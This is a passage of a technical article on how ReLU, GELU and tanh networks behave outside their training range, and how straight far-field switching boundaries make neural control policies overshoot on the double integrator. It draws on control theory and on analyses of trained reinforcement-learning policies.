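According to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), the only activations in the JAX library's collection that scale exactly are ReLU, leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of zeroing them) and the identity. GELU, a smooth activation common in language models, computes $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, so it does not scale exactly.

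GELU never differs from ReLU by more than 0.17, so replacing one with the other changes the network's output by a bounded amount at any distance $l$, while the output generally grows in proportion to $l$. A GELU network's boundary can curve near the target, as a tanh network's can. Farther away, it approaches the same directions as the boundary of a bias-free ReLU network with the same weights. Ziyin and colleagues make a similar claim for Swish, another smooth relative of ReLU. Their claim extends to Swish because their proof uses only an activation's behaviour at large positive and large negative inputs.

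A GELU network can grow in both directions outside its training range, even though a single GELU neuron grows on one side and goes to zero on the other. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained a GELU network with 64 hidden neurons on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output grew on both sides. The 34 neurons with positive input weights dominated on the right, and the 30 with negative input weights dominated on the left. The final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, close to the slopes of ±6 at the edges of the data. At $x = 200$ the network's output was about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

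In repeated tests at widths from 4 to 128, the outputs of 14 of 15 networks grew on both sides. The exception ended training with only positive input weights, so its output on the left returned to a constant. A ReLU network whose input weights had the same signs would do the same.

### Saturation at the output

Output squashing still saturates in a ReLU network. Without biases, the action is

$$a = 5\tanh\big(l\,f(d)\big),$$

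which tends to 5 or −5 in every direction where $f(d)$ isn't zero. In the four-neuron example, the action at $(4, -1)$ is −4.82. At $(40, -10)$ the pre-activation of the final tanh is −20 and the action is −5 for all practical purposes.

The ReLU network is therefore closer to true bang-bang control than a tanh network with small output weights. In a ReLU network, the size of the output weights affects only how soon the action reaches the limit. The action is intermediate only in a band around the switching boundary. In this example, the band extends 1.34 units to each side at every distance.

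The exception is a sector in which every first-layer neuron is off. A bias-free network outputs zero there at any distance from the origin, so the mass coasts.

In classifiers, the same effect appears as overconfidence. With two classes, a network's confidence is the sigmoid of $|f|$, and the sigmoid is a shifted and rescaled tanh. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), multiplying an input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf had proved this for almost all directions, under a mild condition on the weights, in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). They note that the theorem needs an unbounded domain, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Positions and velocities have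 no such built-in limit.

### How soon a trained network straightens

Like the tanh limit, this argument leaves open how far out "eventually" is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, address that question for networks fitted to data by gradient descent. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and follow its output along a direction $v$, at distance $t$ from the origin. As $t$ grows, the change over a further step $h$ satisfies

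$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \to \beta_v\,h,$$

where the slope $\beta_v$ depends on the direction and the training data. The average slope over the step comes within $\epsilon$ of $\beta_v$ at a distance of order $1/\epsilon$. Put the other way round, the remaining error in the slope shrinks as $1/t$.

The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a particular random initialisation, trained on squared error in infinitesimally small steps. In such a network, some neurons still switch on or off at any distance, however large, so the output never becomes exactly straight. The share of neurons that switch between distances $t$ and $t+h$ falls as $1/t^2$, and each receives an input of size about $t$, so their combined effect falls as $1/t$.

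A policy network breaks several of these assumptions. It has perhaps a few hundred neurons, and its training maximises return instead of fitting fixed targets. Rocha and colleagues distinguish the theorem, which describes the function that gradient descent finds, from the straight outer pieces, which follow from the architecture alone. Only the architectural result applies to every ReLU policy, and it doesn't give a rate.

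Xu and colleagues also tested finite networks with two or four layers, on more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each network, they drew 5,000 random directions and took 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the data to about ten times as far out. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions in each direction and measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line. They report in the main text that $R^2$ was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they give the share above 0.99 as more than 96 per cent.

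That threshold is less strict than it looks, because $x^2$ itself would score about 0.95 over the same stretch, and a function that followed $x^2$ out to twice the training range before going straight would score above 0.999. The results rule out curvature that continues, but they don't establish that the networks straightened at the very edge of the data. The paper's plots of individual networks are better evidence for that, since they show straight lines starting close to the edge.

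### When a straight continuation is right

A network that becomes linear outside its training data can still extrapolate correctly if the correct function is linear. Xu and colleagues prove that their infinitely wide network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training data cover all directions from the origin. In experiments, errors outside the training data rose sharply when they restricted some inputs to positive values or held one input constant. A double-integrator policy that rarely overshoots in training mostly visits states in only two of the four quadrants, so its training data might not meet the coverage condition even if the correct policy were linear.

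Among the nonlinear functions tested, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin. Rocha and colleagues add that the training data must include every corner of the function, meaning every point where its slope changes abruptly. For example, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but it won't learn all fifty from data that covers only three.

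Suppose a network has learned $y = x^2$ perfectly up to $x = 10$. Beyond that point, it could continue along the tangent, as a ReLU network roughly does, or stay at 100, as an idealised saturated network would.

| $x$ | True value | Straight continuation | Flat continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 700 | 100 |

At $x = 20$, ReLU's straight continuation is off by 100 and the flat one by 300. ReLU is better here, but its error also grows without limit.

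The output of a trained network with saturating activations can keep changing past the edge of the training data before it flattens. Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although $x^2$ is only 9 at the edge of the data. The output kept rising past the edge because some neurons were not yet saturated there. Tanh networks can do the same, since a sigmoid network is a tanh network with different weights and biases.

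The table compares output values, but where the output changes sign matters most for a squashed controller. The two activations differ much less in where this happens, because far from the target both replace the correct curve with straight lines.

Xu and colleagues also tested tanh networks, which extrapolated $\tanh x$ correctly but none of the other functions. The training data ran from −100 to 100 and the test data to ±200. Since $\tanh x$ is practically constant beyond ±4, the networks only had to continue a constant, and they needed a wide training range to do even that.

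Two-layer networks with the activation $z^2$ extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer ones, which produce higher powers, did not. Straight boundaries are therefore a property of the usual activations, not of neural networks in general. Without biases, $z^2$ still gives boundaries that are rays, because it is positively homogeneous of degree two. With biases, the network can produce a linear term, since $(p+1)^2 - (p-1)^2 = 4p$. A single hidden layer can then compute $p + v^2/10$, which is zero along the correct curve for a mass moving right, at any distance. For a mass moving left, the sign of the squared term would have to change.

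### Reversion to a constant

A well-known finding seems to contradict all this. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that ReLU networks and other common architectures often give nearly the same output for every unfamiliar input, instead of ever larger ones. They trained image and text models on eight datasets with three loss functions, and measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily the two could be distinguished, the closer the models' predictions came to one constant, the best single answer for a model that ignores its input. For squared error, this is the average of the training answers.

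They traced the effect to features, the numbers passed between layers. As they rotated images or added noise, the features in the later layers shrank. A trained layer responds strongly to a small set of input directions, and the features of unfamiliar images lay increasingly outside that set. Little signal from the input remained, so the biases determined the output.

A scaled-up state can't trigger this mechanism in a bias-free ReLU network, because multiplying the state by 10 multiplies the features in every layer by 10. A rotated image, by contrast, keeps the same range of pixel values but points in a new direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, many of which the weights barely respond to. A mass at $(40, -10)$ lies in the same direction as one at $(4, -1)$, and a few dozen weight vectors cover the plane thoroughly. Kang and colleagues' theory also assumes inputs of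 norm at most 1, so it doesn't describe growing inputs.

The reported exceptions support this reading. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to change the prediction, produced larger features and outputs farther from the constant. Impulse noise in photographs of faces had the same effect on a model that estimated age. The model predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because rough texture resembles wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore make the features grow or shrink, depending on how it aligns with the weights.

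Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two findings by suggesting that each holds in different settings. They expect divergence in networks with low-dimensional inputs, unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers, which rescale features inside the network. They expect reversion where inputs are high-dimensional, or where normalisation or a bounded output prevents growth. Normalisation is probably not the main cause of reversion, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinkage in networks without it, and the high-dimensional change of direction is a better explanation.

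The two mechanisms predict different failures in a controller. A policy trained equally on both sides of the target would apply almost no force far from the target if it reverted to its average action. A ReLU policy whose output scales up with the state applies full force there, possibly in the wrong direction. The double integrator has two inputs and clearly belongs to the scaling case. A simulated robot with 17 inputs could show either failure, because a large disturbance may change both the norm and the direction of its state. Kang and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work.

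### Linear regions in trained policies

These arguments all concern networks in general. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) examined ReLU control policies, counting the regions on which each one computes a single linear function. The policies were networks of 18 shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons, trained by PPO on four simulated walking and swimming tasks. One might expect training to create smaller regions around the states the policy visits most, allowing finer control there.

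Along a fixed path taken from the final policy, the number of crossings between regions rose by only about 50 per cent during training. The density of regions along paths of random actions ended up in the same range. The policies had apparently learned mostly by adjusting the linear functions, not by adding many new corners near familiar states. But random actions don't take a robot ten times farther from its usual states, so this comparison gives little information about distant starts.

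Cohan and colleagues also counted crossings along infinite lines through the origin, which are the relevant ones here. The number per neuron stayed roughly constant throughout training. A policy of this size therefore has a limited number of corners along any ray, and is exactly straight after the last one. The counts don't include the distance to that last corner, which is needed to predict behaviour at 40 units.

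The PPO networks started with all biases at zero, so before training each policy was positively homogeneous, and any corners along a ray from the origin were at the origin. Corners could move outwards only if training changed the biases. Along a ray with unit direction $d$, a first-layer neuron with weight vector $w_i$ and bias $b_i$ switches at distance $-b_i/(w_i \cdot d)$. If the weight vector has length 1 and points along the ray, a corner 40 units out needs a bias of −40. Training on states within 5 units gives little reason to expect a bias that large, although a neuron whose weight vector is nearly perpendicular to the ray needs a much smaller one.

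The regions differed between training methods. Policies trained with SAC had far more regions early on but later followed the PPO pattern. Networks trained to imitate finished PPO policies had fewer crossings and showed no general increase. The three groups started from different initial weights, so the experiment can't separate the effects of algorithm and initialisation. The algorithm may influence where a ReLU policy's last corner lies, but it can't give a finite network a boundary that keeps curving beyond that corner.

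## Control theory: why a straight switching boundary causes overshoot

The straight far boundary of a tanh or ReLU network matters more in some systems than in others. On the double integrator, the fastest controller switches on a parabola. A controller that switches on a sloping straight line brakes the mass at the right moment from only one starting distance, and too late from farther out. A tanh network can avoid the resulting overshoot by moving the mass slowly, and some rewards make overshoot the best choice, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in calling it unavoidable.

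### The time-optimal controller

Let $\bar a$ be the acceleration limit, and suppose the mass has $T$ seconds to get from rest at distance $D$ to rest at the target. After $t$ seconds, its speed can't exceed $\bar a t$. With $t$ seconds left, its speed also can't exceed $\bar a t$, or it couldn't stop in time. On a plot of speed against time, these two limits form a triangle with base $T$ and height $\bar a T/2$. Its area, $\bar a T^2/4$, is the greatest distance the mass can cover, so $T$ is at least $2\sqrt{D/\bar a}$. The mass achieves this minimum time only if it accelerates fully for the first half of the time and brakes fully for the second half.

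For a mass that is already moving, the same pattern follows from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a general condition that optimal controls must satisfy. The principle uses a multiplier for the velocity, which measures how much a small increase in velocity would lengthen the remaining travel time. The best action is always full force in the direction that shortens that time. On the double integrator, the multiplier changes linearly with time, so its sign, and therefore the direction of the force, can change at most once. *Analytic Solution of the Time-Optimal Control of a Double Integrator* gives the general solution as two phases of full thrust in opposite directions.

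The stopping distance from speed $v$ is $v^2/2\bar a$, so the mass should start braking when exactly that distance remains:

$$2\bar a\,p = -v\,|v|.$$

The lecture notes *Time-optimal control* implement this rule in a few lines of code, with an acceleration limit of 1. The code computes $p + \tfrac12 v|v|$ and pushes the mass left if the result is positive and right if it is negative. Exactly on the curve, it pushes against the motion to brake. Zhang and colleagues set the action to zero there, which isn't optimal but makes no practical difference, because a coasting mass immediately drifts to the side where it brakes.

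The timing leaves no margin for error. On a trip from 40 units away, if the actuator delivered only 4.5 during braking, the stopping distance would be 22.2 units instead of 20, and even this controller would overshoot by 2.2 units.

### A straight boundary suits one distance

A straight switching boundary replaces the parabola with the line $p = -kv$, and the controller still applies full force on both sides. The constant $k$ is a time in seconds. With a larger $k$, the controller brakes earlier and the line is flatter when position is on the horizontal axis.

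If the mass starts from rest at $p = -P$, its speed while accelerating satisfies $v^2 = 2\bar a(P + p)$. Substituting $p = -kv$ gives the speed at which it reaches the line:

$$v = -\bar a k + \sqrt{\bar a^2k^2 + 2\bar a P}.$$

The mass has travelled $P - kv$ to reach this speed, so it needs the same distance to stop. Only $kv$ remains before the target. It therefore overshoots by

$$P - 2kv,$$

which is zero when $k = \tfrac12\sqrt{P/\bar a}$. With $\bar a = 5$, the best $k$ is 0.707 for a start at 10 units and 1.414 for a start at 40. If $P - 2kv$ is negative, the mass brakes too early and doesn't overshoot.

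The table gives values calculated from these formulas for both lines, not measured on trained networks. Arrival is the moment the mass comes within 0.1 units of the target and stays there.

| Starting distance | Arrival, time-optimal | Overshoot, k = 0.707 | Arrival, k = 0.707 | Overshoot, k = 1.414 | Arrival, k = 1.414 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 s | 0 | 2.6 s | 0 | 7.1 s |
| 20 | 3.8 s | 4.4 | 7.6 s | 0 | 8.5 s |
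| 40 | 5.5 s | 16.3 | 13.2 s | 0 | 5.5 s |
| 100 | 8.7 s | 60.0 | 28.1 s | 28.3 | 19.3 s |

Each overshoot leaves the mass at rest on the other side of the target, where the same formula applies. With $k = 0.707$, a mass that starts 100 units away turns back at 60, then 30, then 10, and then stops on the target.

The switching line that is ideal for a start 40 units from the target makes the approach slow from nearer starts. From 10 units, the mass reaches the line 7.3 units from the target, moving at 5.2 units per second. Braking then takes the state back to the side where the controller accelerates, and accelerating returns it to the line, so the force alternates rapidly while the state slides along the line towards the target. Since $v = -p/k$ on the line, the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor each second, roughly halving when $k = 1.414$. A network with a continuous output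 would apply an intermediate force instead of alternating, and the mass would follow nearly the same path.

Starting from 20 units, the mass crosses this line and brakes at full force for 0.7 seconds before it meets the line again and slides along it. Neither start produces any overshoot, so a test that measured only overshoot would miss this kind of degradation.

The hand-built network of Zhang and colleagues has a far boundary close to $p = -1.73v$ and applies a force of about 4.7. By the same formula, this boundary suits a start about 57 units away, so the network will overshoot when the start is much farther out.

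### Two kinds of scaling

The mismatch arises because distance scales with the square of speed when the acceleration limit is fixed. If a trajectory lasts $\lambda$ times as long, with speeds multiplied by $\lambda$ and distances by $\lambda^2$, its accelerations stay the same, so the same actuator can produce it. With $\lambda = 2$, the best path from 10 units becomes the best path from 40.

Multiplying position $p$ by $\lambda^2$ and speed $v$ by $\lambda$ leaves the parabola $2\bar a p = -v|v|$ unchanged, because both sides grow by $\lambda^2$. The same scaling turns the line $p = -kv$ into $p = -\lambda k v$, so the best $k$ doubles when the starting distance quadruples. Far from the origin, a network's switching boundary is practically unchanged when position and speed grow by the same factor, so it can follow a sloping line there but not the parabola.

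The overshoot as a share of the starting distance depends only on $r = P/(4\bar a k^2)$, the ratio of the starting distance to the distance the line suits:

$$\frac{\text{overshoot}}{P} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1+8r}-1}{2r}\qquad (r \ge 1).$$

The overshoot is 22 per cent of the starting distance when the system starts at twice the ideal distance, 41 per cent at four times and 60 per cent at ten times, and it approaches 100 per cent as the starting distance grows. An actuator twice as strong doubles the ideal distance but doesn't change the percentages at these multiples.

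A trained boundary need not be a straight line through the origin. Suppose a network's boundary follows the parabola as far as the switching point for a start at 10 units, then continues along the tangent. The overshoot is 1.0 from 20 units, 6.8 from 40 and 36 from 100. These overshoots are much smaller than those of the line with $k = 0.707$, which also switches correctly from 10. Good performance at 10 units therefore doesn't determine how badly the controller will do at 40. The tangent still fails for starts far enough away, because the parabola keeps bending away from it.

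Control engineers can avoid the problem by letting the slope change with distance. Morin, Murray and Praly (1998) discuss feedback whose gains, the multipliers on the state, tend to zero as the state norm grows. They use a rescaling method to design bounded controllers that work from every starting state. If the position gain shrinks faster than the velocity gain, then $k$, the ratio of velocity gain to position gain, increases with distance.

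### Avoiding overshoot with a speed limit

The argument that overshoot is unavoidable rests on the assumptions that the boundary still slopes far from the target and that the controller applies full force on both sides of it. Reducing the accelerating force only increases the starting distance at which overshoot begins. If the mass accelerates at 1 and brakes at 5, the line with $k = 0.707$ stops it at the target from 30 units away instead of 10, but it still overshoots from any greater distance.

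The slope is the more important assumption. Here is a tanh network with no biases and only two hidden neurons:

$$a = -5\tanh\big(\tanh(0.1\,p) + 2\tanh(0.2\,v)\big).$$

Far to the right of the target, $\tanh(0.1p)$ is almost 1, so the action is zero when $\tanh(0.2v) = -\tfrac12$, or $v \approx -2.75$. A mass moving left speeds up if it is slower than this and slows down if it is faster, so it settles at about 2.75 units per second towards the target. Far from the target, the switching boundary is straight, as the theory requires, but it runs parallel to the position axis. The velocity neuron stays unsaturated at that speed however far away the mass is.

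This network never overshoots when the mass starts from rest, at any distance. If the mass is approaching the target at a speed equal to its remaining distance, $v = -p$, it must decelerate at a rate of $p$ to keep the two equal. The network brakes harder than that for every $p$ up to 2.75, so the mass's speed never exceeds its remaining distance, in these units, and the mass can't pass the target.

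Avoiding overshoot this way is slow, because each additional 100 units of distance adds about 36 seconds, whereas the time-optimal controller covers 100 units from rest to rest in 8.9 seconds. At a large enough distance, a tanh network that brings the mass to the target therefore either brakes late or moves slowly. Zhang and colleagues are right that such a network can't remain time-optimal, but overshoot is only one possible consequence.

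A bias-free ReLU network can't impose this speed limit, because its boundary consists of rays from the origin. The only such ray with constant speed lies along the position axis, and a boundary there would mean zero force on a mass at rest. A ReLU network with biases can impose the limit. But little in training favors a speed limit in either kind of network if every start is within 4 units and the optimal top speed never exceeds 4.5.

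The idea of a built-in speed limit is much older than deep reinforcement learning. Teel (1992), in *Global stabilization and restricted tracking for multiple integrators with bounded controls*, puts one saturation inside another. For the double integrator the controller is

$$a = -\sigma_2\big(v + \sigma_1(p + v)\big),$$

where each $\sigma$ passes small numbers through unchanged and limits large ones. Far from the target, $\sigma_1$ sits at its limit and acts as a command for a fixed cruising speed. Teel's proof requires that limit to be less than half the range over which $\sigma_2$ is linear. With an actuator limit of 5, the cruising speed is therefore below 2.5 units per second.

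### Saturated linear feedback

The simplest controller with a straight boundary is saturated linear feedback. It multiplies position and velocity by two fixed gains, adds the results and clips the sum to the actuator limit:

$$a = -\operatorname{sat}(k_1p + k_2v).$$

This controller's boundary is the line $p = -(k_2/k_1)v$, so it overshoots from far away much as the table shows, but it always reaches the target eventually. Cristofaro and Zaccarian (2026), in *Nonquadratic global asymptotic stability certificates for saturated linear feedbacks*, describe it as well known that this controller brings the double integrator to its target from every state if and only if both gains are positive.

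The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls as the system moves:

$$V = \frac{v^2}{2} + \frac{1}{k_1}\int_0^{k_1p+k_2v}\operatorname{sat}(s)\,ds.$$

The rate of change of $V$ is $-(k_2/k_1)\operatorname{sat}(k_1p+k_2v)^2$, which is negative everywhere except on the switching boundary. Away from the target, the mass can't stay on the boundary, because no force acts on it there and it coasts off. So $V$ keeps falling until the mass is at rest at the origin. The same calculation works with $5\tanh$ in place of clipping, so a single-neuron tanh policy with the right signs also reaches the target from any distance.

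Tyan and Bernstein (1999), in *Global Stabilization of Systems Containing a Double Integrator*, reach the same conclusion and simulate an example with gains of 1 and 2 and an actuator limit of 1. The mass starts 10 units from the target, moving away at speed 10, and goes through large oscillations that die out. It first travels another 50 units before stopping, 60 units from the target. If we treat the narrow band where the controller isn't saturated as a sharp line, the overshoot formula predicts that the mass then passes the target by about 23 units, and by about 3 on the way back.

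A sloping straight boundary can therefore explain overshoot on the double integrator, but it doesn't by itself explain a mass that never returns. That happens only if the network pushes the mass in the wrong direction in some states, which a tanh network with several sectors can do but a single neuron with the right signs can't.

### Three or more integrators

The guarantee does not extend to the triple integrator, in which the action sets the rate of change of acceleration and is therefore one step further removed from position. Fuller proved, in *In-the-large stability of relay and saturating control systems with linear controllers* (1969), that no saturated linear controller can bring a triple integrator to its target from every state. Teel reports that Sussmann and Yang extended the result in 1991 to any bounded function of a linear feedback and to every longer chain of integrators.

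Scaling suggests why a straight switching boundary causes overshoot. If time is stretched by a factor of $\lambda$ in a triple integrator, acceleration grows by $\lambda$, velocity by $\lambda^2$ and position by $\lambda^3$. As $\lambda$ grows, position therefore dominates a weighted sum of the three, and the controller pushes against the sign of the position almost regardless of velocity and acceleration. On a double integrator, position-only control causes an oscillation of constant size, and adding even a small velocity term makes it shrink. On a triple integrator, position-only control makes the oscillation grow. For example, with an action limit of 1, a mass that leaves the target at speed 1 with no acceleration returns 2.4 seconds later at speed 2, and again 8.7 seconds after that at speed 14.7.

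This failure comes from the controller, not from saturation itself. Teel's nested saturations bring a chain of any length to rest at its target from every starting state. The last variable in the chain settles into the linear range of the outermost saturation first, then the other variables follow one at a time. In *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994) gave stabilising controllers for all linear systems that bounded controls can stabilise globally. One of their two constructions has what they call a "neural-network type" architecture, with one hidden layer. The impossibility result therefore applies to controllers that reduce the state to one weighted sum, not to networks in general.

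These results guarantee that the system reaches the target, but not that it gets there quickly. The exact minimum-time benchmark is also harder to obtain for longer chains of integrators, where the switching curve becomes a curved surface. The triple integrator still lacks a complete and efficient solution when position, velocity and acceleration are limited as well as the action, according to *Time-Optimal Switching Surfaces for Triple Integrator under Full Box Constraints* (2026).

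### Limits set by the actuator

Some failures from distant starts have nothing to do with the controller. Take a system with one variable that drifts away from its target faster the farther away it is:

$$\dot x = x + u,\qquad |u| \le 5.$$

At $x = 5.1$, full force towards the target still leaves a drift of 0.1 away from it. The gap above 5 then grows by a factor of $e$ every second, so $x$ is about 10.5 after four seconds, and no controller can keep it lower. At $x = 4.9$, full force brings the system back to zero in 3.9 seconds, but if the force starts more than about 0.02 seconds late, the system can never return to zero.

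The lowest achievable cost at $x = 6$ is infinite, so the relative extra cost is undefined there, and a policy network that fails from that state has not degraded. A failure at $x = 4$ would be due to the network. For a linear system, Cristofaro and Zaccarian show that a bounded control can return the system to its target from every state only if the uncontrolled system has no exponentially growing motion. The double integrator meets this condition because an uncontrolled mass drifts at a constant speed, so any failure to return is due to the controller.

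Even on the double integrator, longer travel times are partly due to the actuator's limited force. Cristofaro and Zaccarian state that a bounded control can achieve global exponential stability only if the system already settles exponentially without control. Global exponential stability requires the distance to the target to decay at the same exponential rate from every start. A mass with limited acceleration can't achieve that, because the quickest trip from 4,000 units takes ten times as long as the quickest trip from 40.

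Saturation can also cause endless oscillation in a system that would return to rest without control. Tyan and Bernstein examine a three-variable system of this kind. They add linear feedback that would speed up the return if the actuator had no limit, and then impose a limit of 10. From a starting state of $(100, -100, 100)$, the system settles when the intended rate of decay is 28.5 or less, but oscillates forever at 28.6. The controller has no neural network, and the system would settle if it were switched off, so the feedback causes the failure here, not a weak actuator.

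### Rewards that do not ask for minimum time

The policy with the highest discounted reward may overshoot. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection and answer it in one sentence, saying that the difference in objectives isn't the main cause. Whether they are right depends on the reward function and the discount factor.

A reward equal to minus the distance to the target, without discounting, has no built-in length or time scale, so its best switching boundary is again a parabola, though a different one. A calculation over all such parabolas shows that the best one overshoots by about 1.4 per cent of the starting distance. If the reward is minus the squared distance, the best overshoot is about 5.9 per cent, because the squared penalty makes it worthwhile to leave distant states quickly and accept a small error near the target. From 40 units, these overshoots are 0.6 and 2.3 units. Both are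 far below the 16.3 units produced by the straight line that suits a start from 10 units, so the results for these rewards support Zhang and colleagues.

A penalty on the squared action changes the shape of the boundary. If the actuator had no limit and the reward penalised squared distance and squared force, the optimal controller would be linear feedback. Its boundary would be straight at every distance, and it would overshoot by 4.3 per cent from every start at rest. The optimal boundary in the running example bends because the actuator has a limit.

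Discounting is the more serious problem, because it introduces a fixed time scale. A discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the weight of future rewards by a factor of $e$ over about 100 steps. This time, $\tau$, is about 10 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 1 second for one that acts a hundred times a second.

For a mass moving much faster than $\bar a\tau$, the best boundary under a discounted distance reward is itself nearly straight. A little extra speed now brings the mass closer at every moment until it reaches the target, and takes it farther away afterwards. With discounting, the early benefit and the later cost balance when the mass will reach the target in about $1.68\,\tau$ seconds. Allowing for the braking during that time, a mass moving right should switch near

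$$p \approx -1.68\,\tau v + 1.41\,\bar a\tau^2.$$

With $\tau = 1$ second and a start at 100 units, the best policy for this reward overshoots by about 29 units. A controller that stopped exactly on the target would receive less reward. With $\tau = 10$ seconds, the straight part of the boundary begins only at speeds far above 50 units per second, so the formula does not apply to a start at 40 units.

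The slope of a network's switching boundary outside its training range need not be close to the best one for any reward, so discounting doesn't justify every overshoot. It does change how much of an overshoot counts as an error. In the example with $\tau = 1$ second, the best policy for the discounted reward overshoots by about 29 units from 100. If a network overshot by 60, its error would be about 31 units relative to that policy, but the full 60 relative to the minimum-time controller.

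## Networks trained by four algorithms on one control task

The shape of a tanh network's switching boundary far from the target follows from algebra, but the boundary's slope and the distance at which it straightens depend on the weights. Experiments are needed to find out which weights reinforcement learning produces. Zhang and colleagues trained policy networks on the double integrator with DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO, and all four algorithms produced boundaries that straighten with distance. This is good evidence that the straightening begins within a few tens of units, but much weaker evidence that the choice of algorithm makes no difference to how badly a policy degrades.

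### Curved near the target, straight farther out

The networks had three layers of 32 tanh neurons and no biases. After training, Zhang and colleagues released the mass from rest at −10, −20 and −40 and examined each network's action across positions and velocities. In the best-performing agents, the switching boundary curves near the origin and is nearly straight farther out, whichever algorithm trained the network.

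A straight outer boundary is evidence of saturation only if the same network's boundary curves at smaller state norms. The boundaries of these networks did curve there, so the networks were able to represent a curve.

The boundary's slope differs between agents. With position on the horizontal axis, agents with a steep boundary brake late and overshoot, while agents with a flat one brake early and approach the target slowly. The overshoot formula for straight boundaries predicts both outcomes. An agent that applies full force on either side of the line $p = -0.5v$ overshoots by 22 units from a start at 40. With the flatter line $p = -1.41v$, it doesn't overshoot from 40 but is slow from 10. No single straight line can suit all three tests.

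### A DDPG network with one dominant neuron

In one of the DDPG networks, a single first-layer neuron accounts for nearly the whole switch between accelerating and braking. Its weight vector is (0.38, 0.31), and its significance, the jump in the far-field action across its division line, is 9.15 out of a possible 10. Neither action can exceed 5 in magnitude, so both must be at least 4.15, which means the network comes close to bang-bang control far from the target.

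The trained boundary doesn't lie exactly on the division line. It runs parallel to the line, 1.26 units to one side, and Zhang and colleagues checked whether their theory accounts for the gap. The weight vector has length 0.49, so at that offset the neuron's output is

$$\tanh(0.49 \times 1.26) = 0.55,$$

which is the output at which the far-field action changes sign. The check goes further than a visual impression of straightness, because it ties the position of a trained boundary to the network's weights.

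The same numbers give a rough estimate of the network's overshoot from 40 units. A boundary on the division line, $p = -0.82v$, would suit a start 13 units away. From 40 units, with full force on both sides of the boundary, the overshoot would be large in either case, at about 16 units if the 1.26-unit offset delays braking and about 11 if it makes braking earlier.

The offset probably delays braking. The time-optimal parabola bends away from any straight line through the origin, and a network boundary that bends the same way ends up on the late-braking side of its division line. If so, the straight part of this boundary is almost exactly a tangent to the parabola. The tangent with the same slope lies 1.29 units from the division line, compared with 1.26 units for the trained network. It touches the parabola at a speed of 4.1, at the point where the fastest trip from rest at 3.3 units reaches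 its top speed. A network that learned the correct curve for starts a few units away, and continued it along the tangent, would have roughly these weights. The match could be a coincidence, since it comes from one network, but it shows how a policy could be nearly optimal close to the target and still overshoot badly from 40 units away.

The other neurons may not have saturated by 10 units. If all 32 first-layer weight vectors had a length of about 0.49 and pointed in evenly spread directions, about 13 neurons would be unsaturated in a typical direction at norm 10, six at norm 20 and three at norm 40. The policy would then be partly curved at the nearest of the three test starts and close to its far-field limit at the farthest.

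### A PPO network with a fan-shaped boundary

One of the PPO networks makes the same switch with five neurons. Their weight vectors are nearly parallel, so their division strips overlap and the action changes gradually across a fan-shaped region instead of a narrow band.

For example, if the five lines span 10 degrees and each strip extends 6 units to either side, as it does for the dominant DDPG neuron, all five neurons are unsaturated in the middle of the fan out to 69 units, well past the farthest test start. Neighbouring strips overlap out to about 275 units. Beyond that distance they separate, and the action moves from one extreme to the other in five steps.

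Unlike a single strip, the fan also widens with distance. At 400 units, a 10-degree fan is about 70 units across, while a single strip of this kind is still 12. A mass crossing the fan spends longer under less than full force, so it loses time compared with a sharp switch.

Individual significance scores can understate the importance of such a group. If the action changes by 2 at each of the five lines, no neuron has a significance above 2, but the group as a whole reverses the action from full force in one direction to full force in the other.

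The DDPG network and the PPO network therefore build similar boundaries in different ways. Because the comparison includes only one network of each kind, the difference could come from the algorithm or the random initial weights.

### Dead zones

One unsuccessful network that Zhang and colleagues trained has dead zones, regions where the policy pushes the mass away from the target. This is worse than overshoot because a mass that overshoots can still return.

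A sector with the wrong sign isn't always a dead zone. Suppose the mass is to the right of the target, moving right, and the network pushes it further right. Its velocity grows in proportion to time but its distance grows with time squared, so the direction of the state turns towards the position axis. If the mass crosses into a sector where the network pushes left, it slows, stops and turns back. It never returns only if the network still pushes outwards in the last sector before the axis.

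This gives a quick test for any bias-free tanh network whose far-field action on the position axis isn't zero. If the network outputs a positive action for a mass at rest very far to the right, for example at $p = 10^6$, it has a dead zone there and, by symmetry, another on the left.

Training near the target can leave such a zone undetected. Here is a hand-built tanh network with two hidden neurons and no biases:

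$$a = 5\tanh\big(-2\tanh(0.5p + 0.5v) + 3\tanh(0.1p)\big).$$

The first neuron pushes the mass towards the target and damps its motion, while the second pushes the mass away. For small states the first neuron has the stronger effect, because the sum of their contributions is approximately $-0.7p - v$. But the first neuron saturates early and contributes at most 2, while the second neuron's contribution keeps growing towards 3.

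| Mass at rest at | First neuron contributes | Second neuron contributes | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
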